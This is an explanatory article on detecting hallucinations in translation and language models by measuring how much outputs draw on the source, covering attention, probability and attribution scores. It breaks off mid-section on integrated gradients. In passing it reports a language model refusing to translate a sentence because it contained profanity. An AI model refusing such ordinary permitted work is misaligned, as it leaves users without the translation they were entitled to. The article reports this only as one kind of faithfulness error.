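# Detecting hallucinations by measuring how much an output draws on its source

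## Unsupported outputs, and what it takes to detect them

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, describe a German-to-English system that translated "Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen" as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The German tells guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows onto the view, breathe deeply and marvel. The system gave the same translation for a German remark about mobile phones that can do everything except the laundry and the vacuuming.

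A hallucination is output content that has no support in the source. The source is whatever the output should be faithful to, such as a sentence to translate, a recording to transcribe or an image to describe. Hallucinations are rare in good systems, but they are still a problem for users because they read well. In translation, for example, a user who can't read the source language can't tell that anything is wrong. Since about 2018, researchers have looked for signs of hallucination inside the model by measuring how much the output drew on the source.

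### Kinds of hallucination, and errors of other kinds

The sentence about the friendly staff is a fully detached hallucination, meaning that all of the output is unrelated to the source. In a strongly detached hallucination, a large part of the output is unrelated, but not all. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of a German complaint that tickets for buses and the underground cost too much, especially in Stockholm. The system translated it as a statement that a hotel lies in the centre of Stockholm, near the train station, keeping Stockholm but adding a hotel that the German doesn't mention. An oscillatory hallucination erroneously repeats words or phrases. For example, a sentence defining the term aporia came out as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Oscillatory hallucinations can also be detached from the source, but there were too few to be worth subdividing.

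Annotators agree on some of these categories more than others. Two professional translators labelled the same 400 translations, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for full detachment, 0.86 for oscillation and 0.45 for strong detachment. A detector's score on strongly detached hallucinations therefore depends on labels that careful readers often disagree about.

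Some serious translation errors fall outside the definition. Guerreiro and colleagues do not count omissions as hallucinations, though some earlier work did, because an omission leaves out source content and need not add anything. They also exclude mistranslated names and dates, which are failed attempts to translate something in the source. The definition does not depend on how harmful an error is. A wrong date in a contract may do more harm than a stray sentence about hotel staff, which would look absurd to anyone who can read both languages.

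A hallucination in this sense also differs from a false statement about the world. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives an example from the commercial use of large language models for translation. The English source warns about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, but the Dutch output names North Korea. The writer may well have meant North Korea, but the source does not support the addition. Conversely, a translation that faithfully reproduces a false statement is a good translation.

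The North Korea case is a "minimally detached" output, a category Vasileva and Sim added to the older scheme for text that is fluent and largely correct but has a couple of plausible extra words. Language models also produce unsupported text that the older translation systems did not. One model, given "1/3" to translate into Japanese, produced a comment that a fraction needs no translation. Another produced an apology and a refusal to translate a sentence because it contained profanity. *Finding the Translation Switch*, a 2026 paper on how language models begin a translation, broadens the term "hallucination" to cover such outputs. It counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, including output in the wrong language, as a "faithfulness hallucination".

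The older labels are still used, but not always with their original meaning. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala-to-English translation, keeps the fully and strongly detached categories but creates its strongly detached examples by swapping names and distorting numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues had explicitly excluded such errors. Two detection rates for "strongly detached hallucinations" may therefore refer to quite different kinds of error.

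### How a model writes, and where the source comes in

A translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding procedure picks the next token with the help of these probabilities. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, write the probability as

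$$p(y_t \mid x_{1:S},\, y_{1:t-1})$$

where $x_{1:S}$ are the tokens of the source and $y_{1:t-1}$ are the tokens the model has already written, known as the target prefix. So every prediction has two possible supports. At the first step there is no prefix and the source must do all the work. Later the balance can shift a great deal. After "The staff were very friendly and", most English speakers could supply "helpful" without having seen a word of German, and a model that has learned the regularities of English hotel reviews can do the same. According to Voita and colleagues, researchers usually attribute hallucination to exactly this, an inappropriately strong influence of the prefix.

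How the source reaches the prediction depends on the architecture. Nearly all the models in question are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention head. A head computes a weighted average over a set of positions. Each position's attention weight is its share of that average, so the weights add up to one.

An encoder-decoder model has separate parts for reading the source and writing the output. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, list its three kinds of attention: one among the source tokens in the encoder, one among the output tokens in the decoder, and cross-attention, which runs from the output to the source. Because cross-attention is separate from the other two, a researcher can examine it to see what the decoder took from the source. But the cross-attention weights at each step add up to one over the source positions, so their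 total is the same whether or not the source matters to the prediction. Only their distribution can carry information, for example when most of the weight is on a full stop.

A decoder-only model, the type behind most current chatbots, has no such channel. It processes the instructions, source and target prefix as a single sequence, with one kind of attention over all of it. Decoder-only speech and vision models (SpeechLLMs and vision-language models) place encoded audio or encoded image patches in the same sequence. The total weight on the source can vary in these models, but for reasons unrelated to hallucination. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, point out that the source shares attention with a prefix that grows at every step. If attention were spread evenly over a 20-token source and the prefix, the source would get half of the weight after the model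 had written 20 tokens and a quarter after 60, regardless of how faithful the output was. In an encoder-decoder, the cross-attention would still fall entirely on the source.

Fu and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds how much the attention output can change when a source vector changes. For a source of $N$ tokens and a prefix of $i$ tokens, the bound contains the term $1/N$ for cross-attention and $1/(N+i)$ for attention shared between source and prefix. The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because both bounds also contain a second term that does not depend on length and is many times larger than $1/N$ at any useful level of confidence. The derivation also assumes that every position is equally likely to receive attention, which is not true of trained models. The source and prefix do compete for attention weight, but the size of the effect in a given model has to be measured.

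All this affects how well older results apply to newer models. Most of the research on detecting hallucinated translations dates from 2018 to 2023 and used encoder-decoders. In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues described the decoder-only design as dominant among large language models. But translation clearly separates input from output, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, still describes advantages of the encoder-decoder for such tasks.

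### The idea under test

If a hallucinated translation is detached from its source, the source should have had little influence on the computation that produced it. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) apply this idea in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* by measuring source contribution. An attribution method assigns each prediction a share for the source tokens and a share for the target prefix, which add up to one, and the source contribution is the first share. Averaging it over all the tokens of an output gives a single score, and a low score should indicate a hallucination.

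Dale and colleagues present the inference from low source use to hallucination as nearly true by definition, since hallucinations are defined as detached from the source. But using the source and being supported by it are different properties. A bilingual reader can judge support by comparing the two texts, whereas measuring use requires examining the computation that produced the output. A model can draw heavily on a name in the source and still get it wrong, or finish a stock phrase correctly while relying almost entirely on the prefix. Guerreiro and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether their model was detached from the source when it wrote its hallucinations, only that professional translators found the results detached. Whether low use goes with missing support, and how often, is an empirical question. Experiments that remove the source or disable parts of the model can address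 it most directly.

### Internal and external detectors

Detectors based on source contribution are internal, meaning that they use only the model that generated the output. Detectors based on attention weights are also internal, as is Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own output. Seq-Logprob does not measure use of the source, because each token's probability depends on both the source and the output tokens before it, and a low average may simply result from a difficult sentence.

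External detectors use a second model. Some convert the source and translation into vectors and compare them, while others estimate translation quality or test whether each text implies the other. Dale and colleagues also score the output against a human reference translation. They call these reference-based methods oracles because a deployed system has no reference translation.

An external detector is only as good as its second model is in the language being checked. Vasileva and Sim also found that a sentence-similarity score that had worked well on older hallucinations was inadequate for detecting small, on-topic additions. An internal detector needs access to the model's workings, which commercial providers often withhold. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues left the GPT models out of their tests on unaltered input for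 this reason. Vasileva and Sim also had no attention weights at the evaluation stage, so as a substitute they used a separate model to align the words of source and translation. Their program flags any run of two or three output words that have no counterpart in the source. It misses single inserted words, but lowering the limit to one would risk too many false alarms from the occasional word that the aligner fails to match.

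### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a number, so someone must choose the threshold beyond which an output is flagged. Three rates measure how well the threshold works. Recall is the share of hallucinations that are flagged, the false-positive rate is the share of good outputs that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations.

Researchers use summary measures to compare detectors before choosing a threshold. The most common is ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* describes the AUC for patients as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a hallucination detector, it is the chance that a random hallucination scores higher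 than a random good output, and guessing gives 0.5. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives in the data. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore barely better than guessing if a quarter of the outputs are hallucinations, but far better if only one in a thousand is.

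Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer the precision-recall curve when positives are rare, and many have followed them. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject rarity as the reason. Both areas can be calculated by setting the threshold at each hallucination's score in turn and recording the false-positive rate. ROC AUC is one minus the average of these rates. PR-AUC is also one minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the share of all outputs above the threshold, and the average is then multiplied by the share of good outputs. False alarms at the top of the ranking, where the detector flags few outputs, therefore lower PR-AUC far more than those further down. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also defend the ROC curve. The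 choice depends on how the detector will be used, since an editor with time to check twenty outputs a day cares about the top of the list, while a hospital that wants to miss nothing cares about the bottom as well.

Precision at 90% recall is more concrete. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector catches nine in ten hallucinations, then reports what share of the flagged outputs are hallucinations. This measure can rank two detectors in the opposite order from ROC AUC. On one annotated set of German-English translations, Dale and colleagues found that source contribution had a higher ROC AUC than Seq-Logprob (0.849 against 0.830) but a lower precision at 90% recall (12.5% against 13.9%).

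Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are, and this matters more in practice than any choice between curves. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper on hospital warning systems, gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times b}{\text{recall} \times b + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-b)}$$

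with $b$ for the base rate, the share of hallucinations among all outputs. Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is a hallucination, and that a detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 hallucinations, of which it catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good outputs, which makes 999. Of the 1,089 flagged outputs, about 8% are hallucinations. The same detector at other base rates gives the following:

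| Base rate | Hallucinations caught per 100,000 outputs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The range in the table is realistic. When Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues set their detection threshold on well-resourced languages, they considered a hallucination rate of 0.02% to be in line with reported rates. They also measured average rates above 10% for a family of multilingual models translating between English and languages with little training data. A detector that is nearly useless for German may be useful for one of those languages. At 1 hallucination in 1,000 outputs, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

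The share of hallucinations in an annotated test set can differ from the share in ordinary traffic. Paying professional translators to read a thousand good sentences for each bad one would be expensive, so Guerreiro and colleagues gave theirs 3,415 translations that various detectors had already scored as suspicious. About 9% were hallucinations, a high enough share to make precision look better than it would be in ordinary traffic. However, some detector had already wrongly flagged the good translations in the set, so false alarms are probably more frequent among them than among good translations in general.

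## Scores from attention and from output probability

A transformer computes attention weights and token probabilities whenever it generates text, so a detector can use both with little extra computation. Attention scores are harder to interpret than one would expect from their formulas. Attention weights seem to be the more direct evidence of source use because they give each position's share in a head's average, but a position with a large share can still contribute very little to the result.

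### Cross-attention in encoder-decoder models

The cross-attention scores all start from the same table of numbers. For a source of $n$ tokens and a translation of $m$ tokens, $\Omega_{ij}$ is the weight on source token $j$ when the model writes output token $i$, averaged over the heads in the decoder's last layer. Each row of the table adds up to one. Averaging the rows gives the distribution of attention over the source:

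$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Omega_{ij}$$

Attn-to-EOS is the value of $\pi$ for the end-of-sentence token, a marker that follows the last word of the source. Guerreiro and colleagues trace the score to a common belief that a model is ignoring the source when almost all its attention is on this marker. In their German-English system, however, translations with this pattern were mostly correct.

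Attn-ign-SRC is the proportion of source tokens that receive less than 0.2 attention in total over the whole translation:

$$\text{Attn-ign-SRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Omega_{ij} < 0.2\right]$$

Alexandre Berard and colleagues used it in 2019 to filter data. Suppose a source and its translation have ten tokens each, and every step puts 91% of its attention on the full stop and 1% on each of the other nine source tokens. Each of those nine receives 0.1 in total, so the score is 0.9. If the translation had 30 tokens and the same weights, each would receive 0.3 and the score would be zero. A long, repetitive hallucination can therefore go undetected. A translation that stops early can also get a high score, because the rest of the source receives little attention. Guerreiro and colleagues found incomplete translations among those with high scores, which by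 their definition are not hallucinations.

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) measures how unusual the whole distribution $\pi$ is, without specifying a suspicious pattern in advance. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between positions. The work for each move is the amount of probability moved multiplied by a penalty assigned to that move.

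Wass-to-Unif is the distance from $\pi$ to the uniform distribution, which has $1/n$ on every source token. Every move costs the same, however far apart the positions are, and the distance reduces to half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{Wass-to-Unif} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

With four source tokens, the uniform share is 0.25. If $\pi$ is (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80), its entries differ from that share by 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.55. The score is half the sum of these differences, 1.10 / 2 = 0.55, which is how much probability would have to move from the last token to the others to make the distribution uniform. A distribution of (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) scores 0.05. The maximum, with all the attention on one token, is 0.75 for four tokens and 0.95 for twenty.

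The score is the same whether the 0.80 is on a full stop or on the main verb. It also doesn't measure how concentrated attention is at individual steps. If each output token attends only to its own source word, every row of the table is as concentrated as possible, but the average over the rows is perfectly even and the score is zero. That is the right result for a faithful word-for-word translation. But an output that copies the source sentence has much the same attention pattern, and Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report that their detector misses such copies. They suggest catching them by comparing the output string with the source string.

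Wass-to-Data replaces the uniform distribution with the attention of good translations. The researchers took the 250,000 of their model's translations that scored highest on an automatic quality measure and stored $\pi$ for each. To score a new translation, the detector:

1. selects stored translations within 10% of its length, up to a maximum of 1,000,
2. computes the distance from the new $\pi$ to each of theirs, and
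3. averages the four smallest distances.

Good translations vary a lot, so a new one only has to resemble a few of them. Each move is now weighted by the number of positions it covers. Shifting half of the attention by one position counts as 0.5 and shifting it by three counts as 1.5, whereas Wass-to-Unif would treat the two shifts alike.

Removing the length filter lowered the ROC AUC on the annotated German-English translations from 0.84 to 0.81. The filter helps in cases such as a 15-token source that the model turns into 40 tokens of repetition. All of the attention for that output is in the first 15 positions. Good translations of about 40 tokens mostly have sources of a similar length, so their attention extends to around position 40, and the distance is large even if the repetitive output's attention looks normal in other respects. Removing the quality filter, so that translations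 of any quality were stored, lowered the ROC AUC by only about 0.01.

Wass-Combo returns a translation's Wass-to-Data score unless its Wass-to-Unif score is above the 99.9th percentile for the stored translations. In that case, it returns the Wass-to-Unif score, rescaled to the range of Wass-to-Data. Combining the two makes sense because Wass-to-Unif is better at finding fully detached hallucinations and Wass-to-Data is better at finding oscillatory ones.

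### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to one, so the weight must still go somewhere even when none of the available tokens is relevant. In most language models, much of it goes to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such positions attention sinks. They argue that the first token becomes a sink because every later token can attend to it.

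Their main experiment shows that the first tokens of a text matter almost entirely because of their position rather than their content. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 when it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60.

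A sink can take a large weight and contribute little because a head does not average the tokens themselves. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, write the output of a head at position $u$ as

$$O_u = \sum_{i \le u} A_{u,i} V_i$$

where $A_{u,i}$ is the attention weight and $V_i$ is a vector that the head computes from token $i$, its value vector. Suppose that a sink has 75% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, while the other tokens share 25% and have value vectors of length 1. The sink then adds at most 0.075 to the output and the others up to 0.25. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise describes sinks as stores of extra attention that may contribute nothing to the value computation.

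Sinks are also a problem in translation models. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) found in *HalOmi* that most heads of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model, put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence token. The encoder's vector for that token was about a tenth of the usual size, and the large weight probably compensates for this. With four source tokens, Wass-to-Unif would then be at least 0.5 for every translation, good or bad. Even when the researchers removed the token and rescaled the remaining weights, the optimal-transport scores detected hallucinations little better than chance. Sinks may also be why Attn-to-EOS mostly picks out correct translations, since heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token can be normal.

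Some sinks do carry information, though. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink encodes global information that affects what the model writes. Binkowski and colleagues found that the sinks most useful for detecting hallucinations tended to have large value vectors. A detector that discards the first token may therefore lose useful information.

The architecture also affects how much weight goes to sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a gate on each head's output lets the head contribute almost nothing, and the sink disappears. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) that gating cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with fifteen billion parameters, but they could not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters.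 They also describe Kimi K3, a large recent model in which 69 of the 93 layers replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory. Those layers have no attention weights of the usual kind, so the scores in this section could use only the other 24.

### The lookback ratio in decoder-only models

Decoder-only models have no cross-attention, so Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare a head's attention to the context, meaning the prompt and any documents in it, with its attention to the tokens that the model has already written. With $N$ context tokens, and $\alpha_i$ for the weight on position $i$ at step $t$, they define

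$$A_t(\text{context}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_t(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

and the lookback ratio as

$$LR_t = \frac{A_t(\text{context})}{A_t(\text{context}) + A_t(\text{new})}$$

At the first step the model has not written anything yet, so *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models through their attention, sets the second average to zero, which makes the ratio one.

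Both quantities are averages per token, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything has a ratio of 0.5 at every step, however long the output has become. Averaging removes the decline in the source's share that comes only from the output getting longer, but it also means that the ratio is not a share of attention. For example, suppose the model has a 1,000-token article in its context and has written 50 tokens. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the article and 40% to the new text has averages of 0.0006 and 0.008, so its lookback ratio is only 0.07.

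The detector combines the ratios from all 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span of text, then train a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the span is factual. They trained it on the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans, and its judgments matched human ones in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained errors, so hallucinations were far more common than in the translation data.

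The tests compared the ratios with a classifier that used the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The following ROC AUCs are for hidden states from layer 28, one of the three layers they compared:

| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, trained and tested on answers | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Marked spans, trained on answers, tested on summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
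| Marked spans, trained on summaries, tested on answers | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows, trained and tested on answers | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Eight-token windows, trained on answers, tested on summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |

In the tests on marked spans, the detector was given the start and end of each supported or unsupported passage. A deployed detector would not have these boundaries and would have to use something like the eight-token windows. With those windows, the lookback ratios still transferred better than the hidden states, but 0.66 is a modest result. Chuang and colleagues conclude that their detector consistently does better on a new task. This is true for the windows, but not for marked spans when the training data were summaries.

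A detector trained on the 7B model can't be applied directly to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, because the larger model's 1,600 heads don't correspond to those of the smaller one. The researchers ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. On marked spans in answers, the transferred detector scored 0.806 on the 13B model, against 0.933 for a detector trained on that model directly. The researchers also used the detector to choose among eight candidate continuations every eight tokens, which raised the share of correct summaries on a second news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%.

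The regression weights only partly support the idea that hallucinating models neglect the source. In some heads a higher lookback ratio went with factual text, as expected, but in others it went with hallucination. A classifier using only the hundred strongest heads of the expected kind, trained on answers and tested on summaries, reached an AUC of 0.754. One using the hundred strongest heads of the opposite kind reached 0.744, and one using the hundred strongest of either kind reached 0.828. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that heads of the opposite kind need to attend to the output to keep it consistent with itself.

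A later comparison gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that the lookback ratio measures more than use of a source. Binkowski and colleagues tested the ratio and five other attention methods against their own detector, SinkProbe, on four models and seven datasets. For each head, SinkProbe computes the average attention each token receives from later ones and passes the highest values to a logistic regression. It was the best method in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about 0.01 in AUC or less. On all four models, the lookback ratio detected errors better in TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge without supplying a document, than in SQuADv2, where the answer should come from a passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.868 on TriviaQA and 0.776 on SQuADv2. The datasets differ in other ways, but a score that measured only use of a source should not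 do so well on questions that come without one.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) define a version of the ratio for speech that counts only audio tokens on the source side.

### Scores from output probability

In symbols, Seq-Logprob is

$$\text{Seq-Logprob} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_{1:i-1})$$

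This score is based on the hypothesis that a model is less confident when it hallucinates. Dividing by the length $m$ keeps long outputs from scoring badly merely because they contain more tokens. Waldendorf and colleagues use the same name for the total without the division.

Perplexity is $e^{-\text{Seq-Logprob}}$, so an average log-probability of −0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.65. A lower Seq-Logprob always means a higher perplexity, so the two scores rank outputs in the same order of suspicion and are equivalent as detectors.

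Mean token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model did not choose. At each step the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x,\, y_{1:i-1}) \log p(v \mid x,\, y_{1:i-1})$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and the score is the average over all steps. Suppose that the chosen token has a probability of 0.60. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.40, the entropy is 0.67. If 400 alternatives have 0.001 each, it is 3.07. Seq-Logprob makes no distinction between these cases, though in one the model is hesitating between two words and in the other it has hardly any idea what else might fit.

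MC-DSim uses disagreement among dropout samples to test whether a translation is stable. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and is normally active only in training. If it is left on during translation, the same source can produce a different translation each time. Guerreiro and colleagues generate ten such translations and compute their average similarity to the original output with METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely two sentences match. Low similarity is a sign of hallucination. They found that most hallucinations were unstable, but the method would miss one that the model produces every time.

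None of these scores isolates the contribution of the source. Contrastive log-probability, which Dale and colleagues introduce in *HalOmi* for flagging individual words, addresses this by scoring the same token again with an empty source:

$$\log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_{1:i-1}) - \log p(y_i \mid \varnothing,\, y_{1:i-1})$$

If a token has a probability of 0.60 with the source and 0.55 without it, the score is $\log(0.60/0.55)$, or 0.09. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01, the score is 4.1. The ordinary log-probability is −0.51 in both cases. The score is negative when the source makes a token less likely. The sum of the scores for a whole output is the logarithm of how many times more probable the source made that output.

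Of all the probability scores, this one comes closest to measuring source use, and it needs no assumption about what attention weights mean. Like any measure of source use, it can't show whether a token is correct. The score also depends on how the model behaves with an empty source, which may have been rare in training. In the *HalOmi* tests, it was better than the ordinary log-probability at finding hallucinated words, but only for languages with plenty of training data.

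### RAUQ, a mixture of attention and uncertainty

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, combine token probabilities with attention to the output rather than to the source. They noticed that in each layer a few heads usually give a lot of weight to the token just before the one the model is writing, and that this weight tends to drop when the model makes a mistake. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon", and at that word the weight fell sharply in one head of layer 29.

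Their method, Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ), selects the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a confidence for every output token. For the first token this is simply its probability. For later tokens it is

$$c(y_i) = \alpha\, p(y_i) + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c(y_{i-1})$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the token's probability given everything before it, $a_{i,i-1}$ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token and $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The layer's uncertainty is minus the average logarithm of these confidences, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle layers.

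Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, a token has a probability of 0.9, and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.8. If the attention weight is 0.6, the token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.56. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.24, although the token's probability is unchanged. The formula includes the preceding token's confidence because a model can assign a high probability to a word that follows naturally from an earlier mistake.

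With $\alpha = 1$, the attention term vanishes and RAUQ becomes equivalent to perplexity. Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for base models but 0.9 for models trained to follow instructions, for which they also replace the probability with an entropy-based measure. Most chatbots are trained to follow instructions, so attention plays a much smaller part in their scores than readers would expect from the method's name.

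They compared RAUQ with fifteen other methods, using nine language models and twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, reflects how much the average quality of the outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded, with 1 meaning a perfect ordering. On translation with Gemma-2 9B, RAUQ beat the next best method by 0.051. But they measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score that penalises all kinds of errors, so the result does not show how well RAUQ separates hallucinations from ordinary mistranslations. On speech, where Waldendorf and colleagues had hallucination labels, plain mean entropy did slightly better than RAUQ.

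RAUQ seems to conflict with the theory that hallucinations come from too much reliance on the target prefix, since its warning sign is reduced attention to the last token of that prefix. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a hallucinating model relies on general expectations about what usually comes next and less on the immediate context. Similarly, in some lookback heads, attention to the output is associated with factual text. The two views may be compatible, because attention that leaves the preceding token could go to a sink or to earlier output rather than to the source. Still, "attention to the prefix" is too coarse a description of what goes wrong.

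### Costs and requirements

| Score | Needs from the model | Other requirements | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-to-EOS, Attn-ign-SRC, Wass-to-Unif | Cross-attention weights | None | Negligible |
| Wass-to-Data, Wass-Combo | Cross-attention weights | Stored attention from many good translations | About 0.07 seconds per translation |
| Lookback ratio | Attention weights from all heads | 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples | Negligible |
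| Seq-Logprob, perplexity | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None | None |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | None | Negligible |
| Dropout disagreement | Ability to run with dropout on | A similarity measure | Ten more translations |
| Contrastive log-probability | Probabilities with and without the source | None | One more pass over the output |
| RAUQ | Attention weights and probabilities | A value for $\alpha$ | 0.3% more time |

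Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues scored 3,415 translations with Wass-to-Data in just over four minutes without a graphics processor. Wass-to-Unif took less than half a second for all of them. Building the reference set for Wass-to-Data takes more work than the scoring. For *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues translated a million sentences from each language and kept about 600,000 per translation direction after removing the doubtful ones. That filtering partly relied on a separate sentence-similarity model, and they class the method as "gray-area", between internal and external. This many good translations can be hard to obtain for languages with little training data, where hallucinations are most common.

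Reading attention weights is also less convenient than it appears from the table. Efficient software avoids storing the full matrix of weights, and Binkowski and colleagues note that an efficient version of their detector would need custom low-level code. Seq-Logprob needs neither the weights nor custom code, and it would work with any service that returns the probabilities of the tokens it generates.

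## Scores that trace each output word back to the source

To calculate how much the source contributes to a predicted token, an attribution method has to follow the whole computation from the input tokens to that token. Attention weights are only one part of this computation. The methods below differ in which other parts they include and in whether their results can be read as shares of a total.

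### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

In every layer of a transformer, an attention block adds the output of its heads to each position's existing vector (the residual connection) and rescales the sum (layer normalisation). A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The 2023 paper *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that attention weights alone do not faithfully reflect a model's decisions because the rest of the layer also affects how information mixes.

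An attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so an attention sink can have a large weight and still contribute little. It also leaves out the residual connection. In a cross-attention block, the heads bring in information from the source, while the residual carries what the decoder has already computed, including information from the target prefix. The weights add up to one even if the residual is ten times as long as the heads' combined output.

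Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found that these two problems are connected. In almost every layer of their German-English model, the residual tended to contribute more when attention to the end-of-sentence token was higher. They conclude that the model uses this token to skip the source when the prefix is enough, for example when it only has to finish a word.

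Finally, the encoder's own attention has already mixed information from different words into the vectors that the decoder attends to. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that a source token supplies only 41% of the encoder's final vector at its own position, or 47% in a larger multilingual model. An attention weight of 0.5 on the third position therefore passes on about 0.2 from the third token and about 0.3 from other tokens.

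An earlier method, attention rollout, deals with some of this. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) point out in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that this assumes attention and the residual connection always have equal influence. Rollout also ignores the sizes of the vectors.

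### Gradients

Gradient methods include every part of the network. They usually start from the logit of the predicted token, which is the model's raw score for it before conversion to a probability. The gradient of the logit $f$ with respect to an input vector $x_i$ measures how much the logit would respond to a small change in that input. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

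Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$, such as a row of mask tokens, to the real input:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

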